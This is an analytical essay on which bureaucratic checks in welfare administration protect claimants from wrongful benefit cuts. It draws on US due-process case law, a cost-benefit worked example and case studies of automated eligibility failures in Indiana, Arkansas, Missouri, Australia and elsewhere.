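# Which bureaucratic frictions were safeguards: lessons from failures of automated welfare administration

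## How a benefit decision is made and where friction enters

Welfare agencies decide who can receive public money, how much they get, and whether they must repay any of it. Computers have done part of this work since the 1970s. An automated decision system is software that makes an administrative decision or determines its content, whether by written rules or by machine learning. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) names cost as a leading reason why American agencies have adopted such systems. To save money, an agency usually has to drop a step, such as a home visit, a phone call to an employer or a second official's signature. Governments in Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the Netherlands and New Zealand have learned, some of them in court, that some such steps had kept them from taking money from people entitled to it.

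Friction is any step that takes time, money or effort before an agency makes an administrative decision or before the decision takes effect. Much of it is waste. A safeguard is a friction that prevents, exposes or corrects wrongful decisions, and avoids enough harm to justify the time, money or effort it takes. The harm is mostly wrongful deprivation, which means stopping, cutting or reclaiming a benefit that the person had a right to. To tell waste from safeguards, we need to know what each step does, which is easiest to see by following one claim.

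### One claim from start to finish

Joan Pickett is an invented claimant, but the rules she faces are real US rules. She has two children and a seasonal job packing fruit, which pays $3,000 a month from January to June. In July, she applies for food benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which the states run under federal rules.

Filing is easy because federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the state to accept an application with only a name, an address and a signature. An eligibility worker then interviews Pickett and must resolve unclear or missing information with her, not just review the form. She must provide wage stubs and proof of identity and residence, and she gets at least ten days to find them. The household has primary responsibility for this evidence, so Pickett carries most of the burden of proof, which is the duty to establish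 a disputed fact and to lose if one cannot. The agency must help her obtain documents if she cooperates, and it must accept any reasonable document instead of insisting on one type. It may not refuse her before the thirtieth day merely because she missed her first interview.

Administrative burden is what a person must learn, do and endure to claim or keep a benefit. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) divides it into learning costs (finding out that a benefit exists and what it requires), compliance costs (time and paperwork) and psychological costs (the emotional strain of dealing with the state). For SNAP, the interview seems to be the greatest burden. Offices often hold it only during working hours, and *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the barrier that people cite most.

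If the worker approves the claim, the benefit should arrive within 30 days. Figures collected by Ho and colleagues show that in 2023 twenty states met that deadline less than 80% of the time, and Alaska met it 39% of the time. While she waits, Pickett buys food with whatever she has left. If the worker refuses the claim, there is a fair chance the denial was improper. Official quality checks found 45% of SNAP denials improper in 2023, up from 34% in 2019. That figure includes procedural errors as well as wrong decisions, so some of those households may have been ineligible anyway. States pay no penalty for a high rate of improper denials.

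After approval, Pickett must prove her income and eligibility again every six months, every two years, or at another interval, depending on the state. This keeps the agency's information current, but her benefit ends if she doesn't respond. She can therefore lose the money because a letter went astray, even though nothing in her life has changed.

The following spring the state compares its SNAP list with a federal agency's annual earnings records. Comparing different agencies' records to find discrepancies is called data matching. The federal record shows that Pickett earned $18,000 last year, while her SNAP file shows no earnings from July onward. A program that spreads the $18,000 evenly over twelve months will draw a false conclusion from an accurate record, crediting her with $1,500 a month even for the six months when she earned nothing and drew benefits. The Cabinet Office's *National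 Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice*, which governs a large British matching scheme, states that a match may indicate an inconsistency, but that nobody can assume fraud or error until a person has investigated.

American law makes a similar caution mandatory. Under the Privacy Act, an agency may not suspend, reduce or end a federal benefit because of a data match until it has independently verified the information, unless a board of senior officials exempts a narrow class of highly reliable benefit records. The agency must also tell the person what it found and how to contest it, then wait for the reply period to end, which is 30 days where no other rule sets a period. Verification covers the amount of the income, whether the person actually had the use of it, and when she had it. Checking the dates would protect Pickett, because a caseworker who calls the fruit packer would learn in a few minutes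 that her wages stopped in June. The agency pays for the caseworker's time and keeps paying Pickett's benefit during the check.

If nobody rings, Pickett gets a notice. An official has to set out the agency's reasons in it, and Pickett has to open it, understand it and answer in time. If she sends her monthly wage stubs, an official can compare them with the record and close the case. If the letter went to an old address, the official (or the software) decides on the match alone, and Pickett owes money. A debt can do damage that a cut in future payments cannot, because it covers past months, sometimes from years ago, for which the claimant has long since thrown away the paperwork, and the agency can often collect it by holding back part of her later benefits. The burden of proof matters a great deal here because it determines whether the agency or Pickett has to obtain the payroll.

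She can still appeal to a hearing officer who had no part in the decision, and after that to a court. The officer reads the file and listens to her, and the agency has to defend its calculation. Appeals are expensive for the state, but they begin only if the claimant makes the effort to file, so they don't help people who never do.

### Whose time a step costs

The interview in working hours, the wage stubs and the renewal form slow Pickett down. The call to the employer, the written reasons and the 30 days in which the agency must leave her benefit unchanged slow the state down. When the claimant's steps are too demanding, eligible people drop out and the state keeps money it owes them. When the state's steps are too demanding, it keeps paying people who are not entitled to the money, and staff who could be clearing new claims spend their days on old ones. Cutting "red tape" can therefore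 help a claimant if it removes her steps, or hurt her if it removes the state's.

Herd and Moynihan (2020), in *Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19*, argued that the United States should shift burdens from individuals to government, and they offered Social Security, the federal pension programme, as a model that places little burden on recipients. Automation has often shifted burdens from government to individuals. When an agency stops ringing employers, the work of finding out who earned what in which month passes to claimants. The change looks like a saving because claimants' hours appear in no budget.

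Frictions cannot always be sorted neatly by who bears them. A caseworker's check before the first payment takes staff time, but it also leaves the claimant waiting without money. If the caseworker makes the same check a year later, while payments continue, the claimant hardly notices it. If the agency suspends payments first, the claimant bears most of the burden again. Who bears a friction therefore depends on what the claimant is living on while it lasts.

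### Goldberg v. Kelly

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the leading American case on cutting off welfare, on that question of timing. The case concerned due process, the legal requirement that the state follow a fair procedure when it takes something from a person, including notice, reasons and a chance to answer.

New York City already had a procedure that slowed benefit cut-offs, though officials adopted it only after recipients sued. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with the recipient. If doubts remained, a supervisor had to agree and then send a letter with reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could add a written statement. If that official confirmed the decision, aid stopped at once. Only then could the recipient have a full hearing, with witnesses and cross-examination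 before an independent state officer. Counsel conceded in oral argument that the state did not meet its own time limits for holding these hearings.

The Court accepted the letter and its contents but found the procedure inadequate because recipients could not appear in person before the official who made the final decision. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that most recipients could not write well enough to argue a case on paper, and that the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against them could not be relied on to present their side. The fair hearing that would follow was not enough. A blacklisted contractor or a taxpayer who loses an exemption can usually get by during a dispute, but a welfare recipient loses "the very means by which to live while he waits".

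The state therefore had to offer a hearing before it stopped payments. The recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and must have the chance to speak, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer, though the state need not supply one. The decision-maker must not have taken part in the decision under review, must rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and should give reasons. The Court did not require a trial or a formal opinion, and a state could avoid holding an extra hearing by continuing to pay until the full one.

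New York's main defence was that stopping payments before a hearing saved money on both benefits and hearings, because most recipients accepted a cut-off without challenge. The majority accepted that prior hearings would cost more and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but ruled that the interest in avoiding wrongful cut-offs outweighed these costs. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying "money that it does not owe", and that the majority was reading its own sense of fairness into the Constitution. He also predicted that officials who could not easily remove people from the rolls would investigate them exhaustively before letting them on. This last objection is serious because protecting people who already receive a benefit may make it harder for applicants to get one.

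The majority in *Goldberg v. Kelly* gave no figure for how often New York cut off eligible people. Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* made the risk of error an explicit part of a general test for due process.

Other countries provide similar protections through statute and administrative law. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that administrative law in most democracies requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions to the people affected. New Zealand's Social Security Act goes further by requiring the welfare ministry to review a standard for automated decisions, which was updated in May 2026 (New Zealand Gazette, *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018*, 2026). Legislators can also widen what such standards have to cover. Three weeks after the update, parliament passed a bill allowing broader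 use of automated decisions. The responsible minister defended the bill as a gain in efficiency and consistency (National Party, *Improving welfare system efficiency*, 2026).

### Three kinds of automation

The simplest kind of automation applies fixed rules. Programmers write the conditions of the law into code, which checks each claim against them. New Zealand's system works this way. The Ministry of Social Development's *Automated decision making fact sheet* (2025) describes simple rules that can trigger a review, request information or stop a benefit, with no generative AI.

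Statistical risk scoring, by contrast, uses a model that learns from past cases which features tended to go with fraud, error or harm, and then ranks new cases. For example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania uses historical child welfare records to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of abuse or neglect. Officials can use such a score to decide which cases to examine, but it cannot establish what a particular family did.

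An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and acting on other systems with limited supervision. Given Pickett's file, an agent could in principle spot the mismatch, write to the employer, draft the notice and open the debt, work now divided among several people. Rystrøm and colleagues, who divide the field more finely into five classes, cite Estonia's government chatbot, Bürokratt, as an early example. Developers are rebuilding it so that a language model can query state databases to answer citizens.

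Most of the failures examined here came from simple rules and data matching. Rystrøm and colleagues reach the same conclusion about American state eligibility systems, where the usual fault was a wrongly coded rule. Calo and Citron add that programmers mostly introduced such errors by mistake or inattention. Colorado's system ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. Even in simple code, such mistakes were hard to challenge because many of the systems kept no audit trail showing why they had reached a result.

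Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, raised debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over fortnights, as in Pickett's case. After dropping an upfront check of payroll records, Britain's tax authority opened 23,794 enquiries in 2025 and suspended child benefit at the start of each, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The Dutch tax authority, which used a machine-learning risk model to choose some of the claims it checked, wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefit. Michigan's automated system accused nearly 40,000 applicants for unemployment benefit of fraud, and Ho and colleagues put its error rate at 93%. Indiana replaced local caseworkers with call centres and online forms, then closed cases over missing paperwork. Arkansas replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm,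 which Calo and Citron report cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In New Zealand, close to 15,000 pensioners missed a winter energy payment in 2026 because they had not confirmed their eligibility, although the payment has no means test, as Oliver points out in *What’s going on at the MSD?* (2026).

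## How to test whether a procedure is a safeguard

The phone call that would have saved Joan Pickett from a false debt looks the same in an agency's accounts as a form nobody reads, because both take staff time and slow the case down. Scholars have tried to tell such steps apart since the 1970s. Madsen, Mikkelsen and Moynihan (2020), in *Burdens, Sludge, Ordeals, Red Tape, Oh My!*, count four traditions of research on these frictions, and a step that counts as waste in one tradition can be sound in another.

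### What counts as waste

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman argued in *Red Tape* (1977) that one person's red tape is another's protection. According to Sa's *Research Synthesis on Red Tape* (2017), Kaufman expected procedures to multiply as a society grew more concerned with individual rights, since each rule usually meets somebody's need. On Sa's reading, Kaufman did count pointless constraints and unnecessary slowness as waste. But a hurried manager and Pickett would probably disagree about whether the call to her employer was pointless.

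Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public administration, wanted a definition of red tape that did not depend on whom one asked. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration* (2022) quotes his 1993 version: rules that stay in force and burden an organisation but have "no efficacy for the rules' functional object". Some of these rules never had a legitimate purpose, and others outlived theirs. By this definition, the call to the employer is not red tape, because it catches wrong dates. The SNAP interview isn't red tape either, because it collects information, however many eligible people it drives away. The definition does not cover a rule that works but burdens people too much, though Bozeman also described "stakeholder red tape", meaning rules that serve nothing a particular group values.

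Many later researchers measured red tape by asking managers whether rules got in their way. According to Sa, Donald Moynihan and Pamela Herd object that the effect on citizens matters more. Their objection is strong in a benefits agency, because managers see the burden a procedural check imposes but seldom meet anyone it protected.

Leisha DeHart-Davis instead studied what makes a rule good. Her team interviewed more than 200 local government employees and surveyed over 2,000. In the UNC School of Government's *Green Tape in Organizations* (2015), she describes "green tape" as written rules that follow logically from their purpose, impose no more control than that purpose requires, apply consistently and make sense to the people who must follow them. Australia's income averaging was uniform and easy to explain, but it would have failed her test of logic for the same reason it would have misjudged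 Pickett.

Herd and Moynihan's evidence of waste is mostly that eligible people go without benefits. *Reducing Administrative Burdens* (Moynihan and Hybschmann, 2025) cites an estimate that Americans leave $140 billion in authorised benefits unclaimed each year, although burdens may not explain all of it. Some economists have defended such burdens as "ordeals". As Moynihan describes the theory in *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?*, people who do not really need a service will give up on an onerous process and leave the service to those who do. That seems doubtful for welfare, because the poorest claimants often have the most urgent problems and the least attention to spare for forms. An ordeal may well screen out people who need the help.

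In *Sludge and Ordeals* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses Richard Thaler's word "sludge" for the friction people meet when they try to get something done. Sunstein once ran the White House office that oversees federal paperwork. Americans spent 9.78 billion hours on that paperwork in 2015, or $195.6 billion at $20 an hour. He would put each burden to a cost-benefit test, and accepts that some would pass because they keep out ineligible people, slow down rash decisions, protect privacy or direct help to those who need it most.

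Agencies most often defend a procedure by saying that it keeps out ineligible people, but counting errors does not settle whether that justifies it. Sunstein imagines automatic enrolment that brings in 200,000 eligible people and 200,001 ineligible ones. Some readers may think the extra payments do little harm if they go to poor families just over the limit, while others may think any payment outside the rules is a grave wrong. Sunstein finds the most extreme form of the second view hard to defend, but he does not say how much weight to give to paying ineligible people compared with missing eligible ones.

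Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, expresses the cost-benefit test as a formula that favors dropping a step if the money, time and stress saved exceed the loss in the quality of results, including any rise in errors. This comparison requires assigning a value to the errors. Atzori concedes that, unless there is a controlled trial, estimating the loss means speculating about what would have happened without the step.

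### *Mathews v. Eldridge* as a rule

American courts reached a similar balance in deciding when the Constitution requires the state to add a step. Eldridge had received disability benefits for a few years when the state agency that monitored his case sent him a questionnaire. After reading his answers and reports from his doctor and an independent consultant, the agency wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended in May 1972 and offered him time to send more evidence. He disputed one point about his condition and replied that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. His benefits stopped after July. He could get a full hearing only after the payments had ended, so he sued, and two lower courts ruled for him.

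In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the majority reversed them. It weighed three things:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly take it away, and how far an extra safeguard would probably reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the money and work an extra safeguard would require.

Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the majority expected a worker wrongly cut off to suffer less than the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. Medical reports also left fewer questions for a hearing to resolve. Eldridge could see the agency's evidence and answer it in writing, and he would receive back pay if he won. Given these points, the majority thought hearings on demand for everyone would cost too much. Justice Brennan, who wrote *Goldberg*, dissented.

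The same balance can serve as a rule for any step. Keep the step if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the fall in the probability of wrongful deprivation that the step achieves, L is the loss that one wrongful deprivation causes, and C is the step's full cost per case. The Court wrote no equation, and the burdens it listed were the government's own. C is wider here. It includes delay, payments that continue to ineligible people, claimants' time, and the losses of eligible people who give up because of the step.

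This last item needs measuring because people predict it poorly. Sunstein describes an experiment in which participants put their chance of mailing in a form for a cash reward within 30 days at about 80%, but only 31% did. Reminders made no difference, and neither did telling people how few others had mailed theirs. When the researchers removed a page that participants had to print and sign, the share who mailed the form rose to about 54%. An agency that asks claimants whether they can complete a new form should expect similarly optimistic answers.

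### A worked example

Suppose a data match flags 10,000 people as ineligible and 30% of the matches are wrong. If the agency acts on all of them, 3,000 eligible people lose their payments. A clerk can check a second record for £5 a case, which clears 40% of the wrong matches. Checking all 10,000 cases costs £50,000 and prevents 1,200 wrongful suspensions, or about £42 for each one prevented. Δp in the rule is therefore 0.12, and the £5 check is worth making if a wrongful suspension does more than about £42 of harm.

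Besides clerks' time, C includes payments to ineligible people. The other 7,000 matches are correct, but the clerks will wrongly clear some of them. If they clear 2%, 140 people will each collect another £500 before the next review. If the check takes a week and the agency keeps paying everyone £25 a week while it lasts, the 7,000 ineligible people will receive a further £175,000.

| Costs counted | Total | Per wrongful suspension averted |
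|---|---|---|
| Clerks' time | £50,000 | £42 |
| Also ineligible people wrongly cleared | £120,000 | £100 |
| Also payments during the week's delay | £295,000 | £246 |

More than half of the final cost comes from the delay. A one-minute lookup would be far better value than a letter to an employer, which is a good reason to automate the check instead of dropping it.

Whether £246 is too much depends on L. A family with other income that gets its £25 a week back after a month has perhaps lost less than that, but a family that misses the rent has lost more. The figure is also based on counting each pound paid to an ineligible person as a pound wasted. On the more forgiving of Sunstein's two views, each of those pounds would count for less.

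The quality of the data matters as much as the quality of the check. If only 3% of the matches were wrong, the same clerks would avert 120 suspensions at a cost of £417 each, counting only their time. This arithmetic supports the Privacy Act's exemption for highly reliable benefit records. Whether a check is a safeguard therefore depends partly on how often the data are wrong. Britain's tax authority dropped a payroll check of roughly this kind before its child benefit suspensions, and whether that was sensible depended on the error rate in its travel data.

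### Four questions the formula leaves out

A procedure can be a safeguard only if it can change the outcome. Nevada's unemployment agency contracted with Google for a tool that reads transcripts of appeal hearings and recommends a decision. According to Ho and colleagues, the tool reportedly cut the work from several hours to five minutes, and officials promised that a human would review every case. A former deputy director at the federal Labor Department worried that reviewers under pressure to clear a backlog might merely tick a box. This would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. If the reviewer never disagrees with the tool, Δp is zero and the review is wasted effort, even if it costs little.

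The next test is whether the step is independent of the system it checks. The American No-Fly List caught people whose names resembled a suspect's, and an official who looks up the same name again will find the same match. Reviewers may also lack the expertise to find errors. Calo and Citron recount that when Arkansas defended its home-care algorithm in court, the agency and its partners admitted that they had not detected the errors the claimants' side found, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to do so. An internal review by those officials would have added very little.

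A total cost also conceals who bears it, and the usual way of valuing time makes this worse. If an agency values claimants' hours at their wages, an unemployed person's day in a queue is valued at nothing, and the cheapest design is always the one that moves work onto people without jobs. Atzori tries to avoid this by valuing unemployed people's time based on leisure and job search. Even a fair valuation doesn't account for an agency being able to absorb £5 more easily than a claimant can absorb a lost morning.

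Finally, does the step reveal errors common to many cases? Suppose that 2,000 of the 3,000 wrong matches come from one fault, such as averaging a seasonal worker's income. Clerks who only correct cases one by one will prevent 1,200 wrongful suspensions this year and have to do the same next year. If they also record why each match failed, the agency can fix the fault and correct the cases they missed. The check will then prevent only 400 suspensions among 8,000 matches, at a cost of £100 each in clerks' time instead of £42. It will be worth less, and may eventually become one of Bozeman's good rules gone bad.

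Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, and Ho and colleagues both conclude that individual appeals do little to fix systemic problems. Checking a random sample of cases works better. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, recommend that agencies regularly set aside some of a system's outputs for people to check, which also keeps staff practised in the work. A few hundred cases would be enough to expose a fault that causes a fifth of all matches.

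### The quarrel over procedure

The law professor Nicholas Bagley argued in "The Procedure Fetish" (2019) that procedures meant to restrain government can stop even progressive governments from achieving their goals. Jennifer Pahlka's *Recoding America* (2023) makes a related argument about government technology. Ho and colleagues cite it when they describe agencies that face modern caseloads with 1970s computers and 1930s bureaucratic constraints.

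This position is persuasive because people are left waiting for benefits. Martin and colleagues note that American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic and fewer than 60% when applications surged. Missouri's food benefit agency required an interview to establish eligibility but had too few staff to hold it. At one office, the queue went out of the door and the wait was over two hours. The agency then refused people because they had not been interviewed. A federal court ordered monitoring of the agency's performance after claimants argued that these denials violated due process.

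New protections can do similar damage. In 2023 the White House budget office proposed letting people opt out of AI review of their benefits where practicable. Martin and colleagues object that if the opt-out covered software that only checks forms for blank boxes, agencies would have to run a second, manual system, and everybody would wait longer.

An agency cannot work out which steps to cut from general complaints about procedure. In Missouri, the problem was an interview that claimants had to complete and the state had failed to staff. An agency can drop or simplify such an interview and still check earnings records before it stops payments. Michigan's unemployment agency made decisions quickly, but with a 93% error rate, its speed did not help claimants.

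Danielle Citron warned in "Technological Due Process" (2008) that automation removes protections, such as an explanation of the decision, without anyone deciding to remove them. The Colorado benefits system that cut off breast cancer patients applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public notice and comment. It refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, in violation of state law. A programmer's mistake in coding a rule affects everyone the rule applies to, rather than only the people on one caseworker's caseload.

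Citron also argued that courts that weigh costs and benefits case by case overlook that one change to a program may affect thousands or millions of decisions. A £200,000 test of the code looks expensive beside a single claim, but spread over a million decisions it costs 20p each.

The reply is that the human system was often bad too. Engstrom expects that there is a success story for every horror story about automated government, and complains that critics keep returning to Michigan's decade-old system. This is a fair warning against judging automation by its worst cases. Citron has moved some way towards this view. In 2021, she and Ryan Calo argued that the aim should not be to restore what existed before automation, and that agencies should adopt technology where it improves on what they could already do.

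Ho and colleagues want to settle such comparisons by measurement, and they even say that evaluation is due process. An agency that does not know its error rate cannot estimate Δp, so it cannot do the balancing that *Mathews* requires. They criticize the federal litigation over Michigan's system because it centered on the wording of notices, with little attention to how the software was designed and supervised.

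Measuring the accuracy of official advice is practical. After Congress asked about the tax authority's telephone help line in 1978, government auditors found that it answered about 96% of calls and gave correct answers to about 87% of questions. The tax authority later set up its own programme of test calls, and reported 90.4% accuracy in 2023. An early computer system that guided staff through callers' questions seemed to raise accuracy by 21% in a pilot, but the auditors pointed out that the pilot had not accounted for whether staff used the system properly, or at all. The White House budget office then refused further money until the tax authority had done more testing.

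Two weaknesses remain in treating accuracy as due process. First, an evaluator who compares Colorado's decisions with its software code will find them highly accurate, because the error was in the code, so the test has to compare decisions with the law. Second, a system that is right 98% of the time is still wrong about 200 people in every 10,000, and they need reasons and a hearing to show that they are among the 200. Ho and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They cite Jerry Mashaw's argument that the case law on due process neglects dignity, transparency and trust, and they want evaluations to cover more than accuracy.

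They also raise the objection that if their proposal makes only AI systems pass tests, agencies will keep untested human systems that may be worse. In response, they suggest scaling the testing to the risk, allowing small pilots, and letting an agency that has never measured its staff's performance do so while it introduces the software. Bagley and Ho have written together against blanket rules for AI, so the camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

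Bagley and Citron differ most on what to do when nobody has measured a step's effects, which is the usual situation. Someone persuaded by Bagley will be inclined to cut the step, and someone persuaded by Citron to keep it. It seems better to keep staff checks by default and cut forms and interviews that claimants must complete. The cost of an unnecessary staff check is visible in the budget, while an agency that removes a necessary one may not find out for years, since many of the people it harms never appeal. The harm done by unnecessary forms and interviews is harder to see, because the people they drive away leave no trace in the file.

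The results of a trial should override either presumption, and Atzori recommends testing the removal of a step before making it permanent. In the invented example, an agency that wanted to drop the check could keep it for a random tenth of the matches. That would cost £5,000 in clerks' time and identify about 120 people whose payments the agency was about to stop by mistake.

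## Paperwork that removed eligible people from benefits

Indiana unintentionally ran something close to such a trial between 2007 and 2009. The state replaced welfare caseworkers with call centres and online forms in 59 of its 92 counties, then abandoned the system because it performed badly. The other 33 counties kept their caseworkers throughout, which later allowed two economists to compare the two groups. Automation gave claimants more paperwork and took away the caseworkers who had helped them with it, although officials had expected it to make claiming easier.

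### How Indiana replaced its caseworkers

Governor Mitch Daniels announced the change in 2006, complaining of high error rates, fraud, waste and very poor service. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) also reports worries that close relationships between caseworkers and recipients invited fraud. In one case, a caseworker colluded with members of an Indianapolis church to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash aid. The evidence for the complaint about errors was weaker. Indiana's SNAP error rates slightly exceeded the national average in 2007 but were lower than those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

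In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. The state still made the final decisions on eligibility, while IBM helped process applications and renewals.

Each caseworker used to have a list of families, whom they met in person and guided through the whole application. Then a computer system began putting each task in a queue, and claimants reached a different operator every time they rang. Without someone who knew their case, claimants made more mistakes on their forms, though the new system allowed fewer. Staff often assumed that a mistake was the claimant's fault and treated it as a refusal to cooperate, which was enough to end a benefit. The notices did not identify the mistake, so the claimant could not correct it. One woman lost her benefits for missing her renewal interview while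 she was in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she rang the call centre to explain.

IBM also wanted every record in electronic form, so claimants had to resubmit documents that the state already held on paper. Some could not find them in time. Others sent them and heard nothing, because about 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed by December 2007, and nearly 283,000 had gone missing by early 2009. A single missing document could be enough for a refusal. Call centre workers who fell behind sometimes recommended refusing an application early because this made their work look timely.

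The hour a caseworker spends explaining a form appears in a budget as overhead. In Indiana, that hour had also let someone notice a missing payslip before it led to a refusal. It was a safeguard, although no rule described it as one and officials listing the agency's procedures would probably have left it out.

### What the comparison found

Wu and Meyer linked welfare records on nearly 3 million recipients to federal tax records. They could not simply count how many people left the rolls after automation, because the Great Recession was pushing SNAP applications up at the same time. They therefore used a method called difference-in-differences:

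effect = (change in automated counties) − (change in other counties)

If enrolment grew by 5% in the automated counties and by 20% in the others, the estimated effect would be a loss of about 15 percentage points, even though no county's rolls had shrunk.

The causal claim looks sound, though it assumes that enrolment in the two groups of counties would have moved in parallel without IBM. The state did not choose the automated counties at random, and they were poorer and more rural than the others. But SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved in step for 18 years before automation. Adding border counties in neighbouring states to the comparison barely changed the result, and enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, showed almost no effect.

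The falls differed greatly among the three programmes. They were largest in Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children, and smallest in Medicaid.

| Programme | How often recipients renewed | Fall in enrolment after one year | Rise in monthly exit rate, in percentage points | Gap six years after the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | Every 6 months, plus reports of every income change | 24% | 1.05 | None |
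| SNAP | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% | 0.74 | 3%, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% | 0.04, not statistically significant | 2% |

The number of people joining fell by similar amounts in all three. The difference came from people already on the rolls, who had to renew (or "recertify") their claims. Suppose each renewal carries an extra 5% risk that an eligible family loses its benefit over paperwork. One renewal a year would remove 5% of these families, and two would remove almost 10% (1 − 0.95²).

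Another possible explanation is that TANF families are poorer than Medicaid recipients and so less able to cope with a bad system. Wu and Meyer tested this by looking only at people who received all three benefits before automation. Over three years, TANF enrolment in this group fell by 11.5%, SNAP enrolment by 4.2% and Medicaid enrolment hardly at all. These were the same people, so their ability to cope cannot explain the difference. The test does not isolate the effect of the renewal interval, though, because the programmes also differ in how much help people get with enrolling. Hospitals have a financial reason to sign patients up for Medicaid, while TANF is meant to move families off welfare.

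Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices. TANF enrolment eventually caught up with that of the other counties, probably because Indiana limits adults to 24 months on the programme, so most people IBM's system removed would have left by then anyway. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower four years after the system ended. Wu and Meyer do not establish why. Slower turnover may partly explain this, since 76% of new Medicaid recipients in Indiana were still enrolled a year later, compared with 30% on TANF. If a person who would have stayed on Medicaid for years is removed and does not reapply, enrolment remains lower for years, and she may see little reason to reapply until she falls ill.

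### Whether the burdens removed the right people

A fall in enrolment is not necessarily harmful. Indiana's officials wanted to stop fraud, and economists who defend "ordeals" would expect a harder application process to leave the money with those who need it most. In some economic models, a burdensome application can be worthwhile even if it turns away a few eligible people, provided it keeps out enough ineligible ones.

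Some evidence supports them. The share of SNAP cases with overpayments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, so some of the people who came off the rolls were probably ineligible. However, these figures cover the whole state and don't distinguish the automated counties from the others. People who remained on SNAP in the automated counties were also slightly poorer than before, with incomes about 2.8% lower relative to the comparison counties. An analyst who looked only at this average would conclude that automation had improved targeting.

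Wu and Meyer found that new SNAP recipients in the automated counties had incomes 8.9% lower than the comparison would predict and a disability rate 6.7% higher, so the new process mostly deterred better-off people from applying. But the people leaving SNAP also had incomes 7.9% lower than predicted and a disability rate 5.1% higher, and they had been on the programme longer, which means the system was removing the people who needed the benefit most at renewal.

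Their explanation is that burdens drive away both people who need little help, who decide the form is not worth the trouble, and people in serious difficulty, who cannot manage it. Those who need little help mostly appear as applicants and seldom stay long, so people facing renewal are disproportionately those in serious difficulty. This could also explain why an earlier study of first-time SNAP applicants found that application burdens improved targeting, while another, of people renewing, found the opposite.

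The argument that burdensome paperwork screens out people who need a benefit less therefore has some support at application and very little at renewal. Even at application the support is weaker than it looks, because better-off people who give up may still have been entitled to the benefit. Collusion between caseworkers and claimants is a real problem, but asking an honest family for a second copy of their payslips does not solve it, and people committing fraud have every reason to return the form on time.

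### Reporting work in Arkansas

Indiana's burdens came mostly from bad administration, but Arkansas adopted its reporting requirement as policy. From June 2018 the state required some adults on Medicaid, starting with those aged 30 to 49, to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activities, or to show that they were exempt. At first they could report only through a website, which was unavailable overnight. Anyone who did not meet the requirement in three months of a calendar year lost coverage for the rest of that year. More than 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of 2018, and a federal judge stopped the rule in March 2019.

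A 2019 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states. It found that the share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 without insurance rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018, with no significant change in employment. More than 95% of the people subject to the state's Medicaid work requirement already met it or should have been exempt, so it could have raised employment only among the remaining few. Everyone else had to prove that they met the requirement or were exempt, and many had not heard that they had to.

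Congress adopted the idea nationally in its July 2025 budget law. States that expanded Medicaid must apply an 80-hour monthly work requirement to most adults covered by the expansion by January 2027, though the federal government may give some states longer. The law exempts several groups, including parents of younger children and medically frail people. It also extended SNAP's work rules to people up to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is at least 14.

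The designers of the Medicaid rule did learn from Arkansas. States must check available data, such as payroll records, before asking a person for proof. If the data don't show that someone qualifies, that person has 30 days to respond. States therefore need software that links Medicaid files to wage records. Many volunteers and people paid in cash won't appear in those records and will still have to find their own evidence. The law also makes these adults renew every six months instead of every twelve. In Indiana, Medicaid lost far fewer people than TANF, probably in part because it required renewal only once a year.

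### How a delay became a refusal

A claimant can do everything a rule asks and still be refused if the agency has too few staff to respond, as happened with SNAP interviews in Missouri. The agency had federal permission not to schedule interviews. Instead, it sent applicants a letter telling them to call within five days, and it refused those who had not completed an interview within 30 days of applying. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses records from the resulting lawsuit, *Holmes v. Knodell*, to work out how the phone queue led to refusals. One plaintiff called ten times in three days, and callers gave up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Nearly half of the agency's denials were for a missed interview, and the judge ruled that this violated due process.

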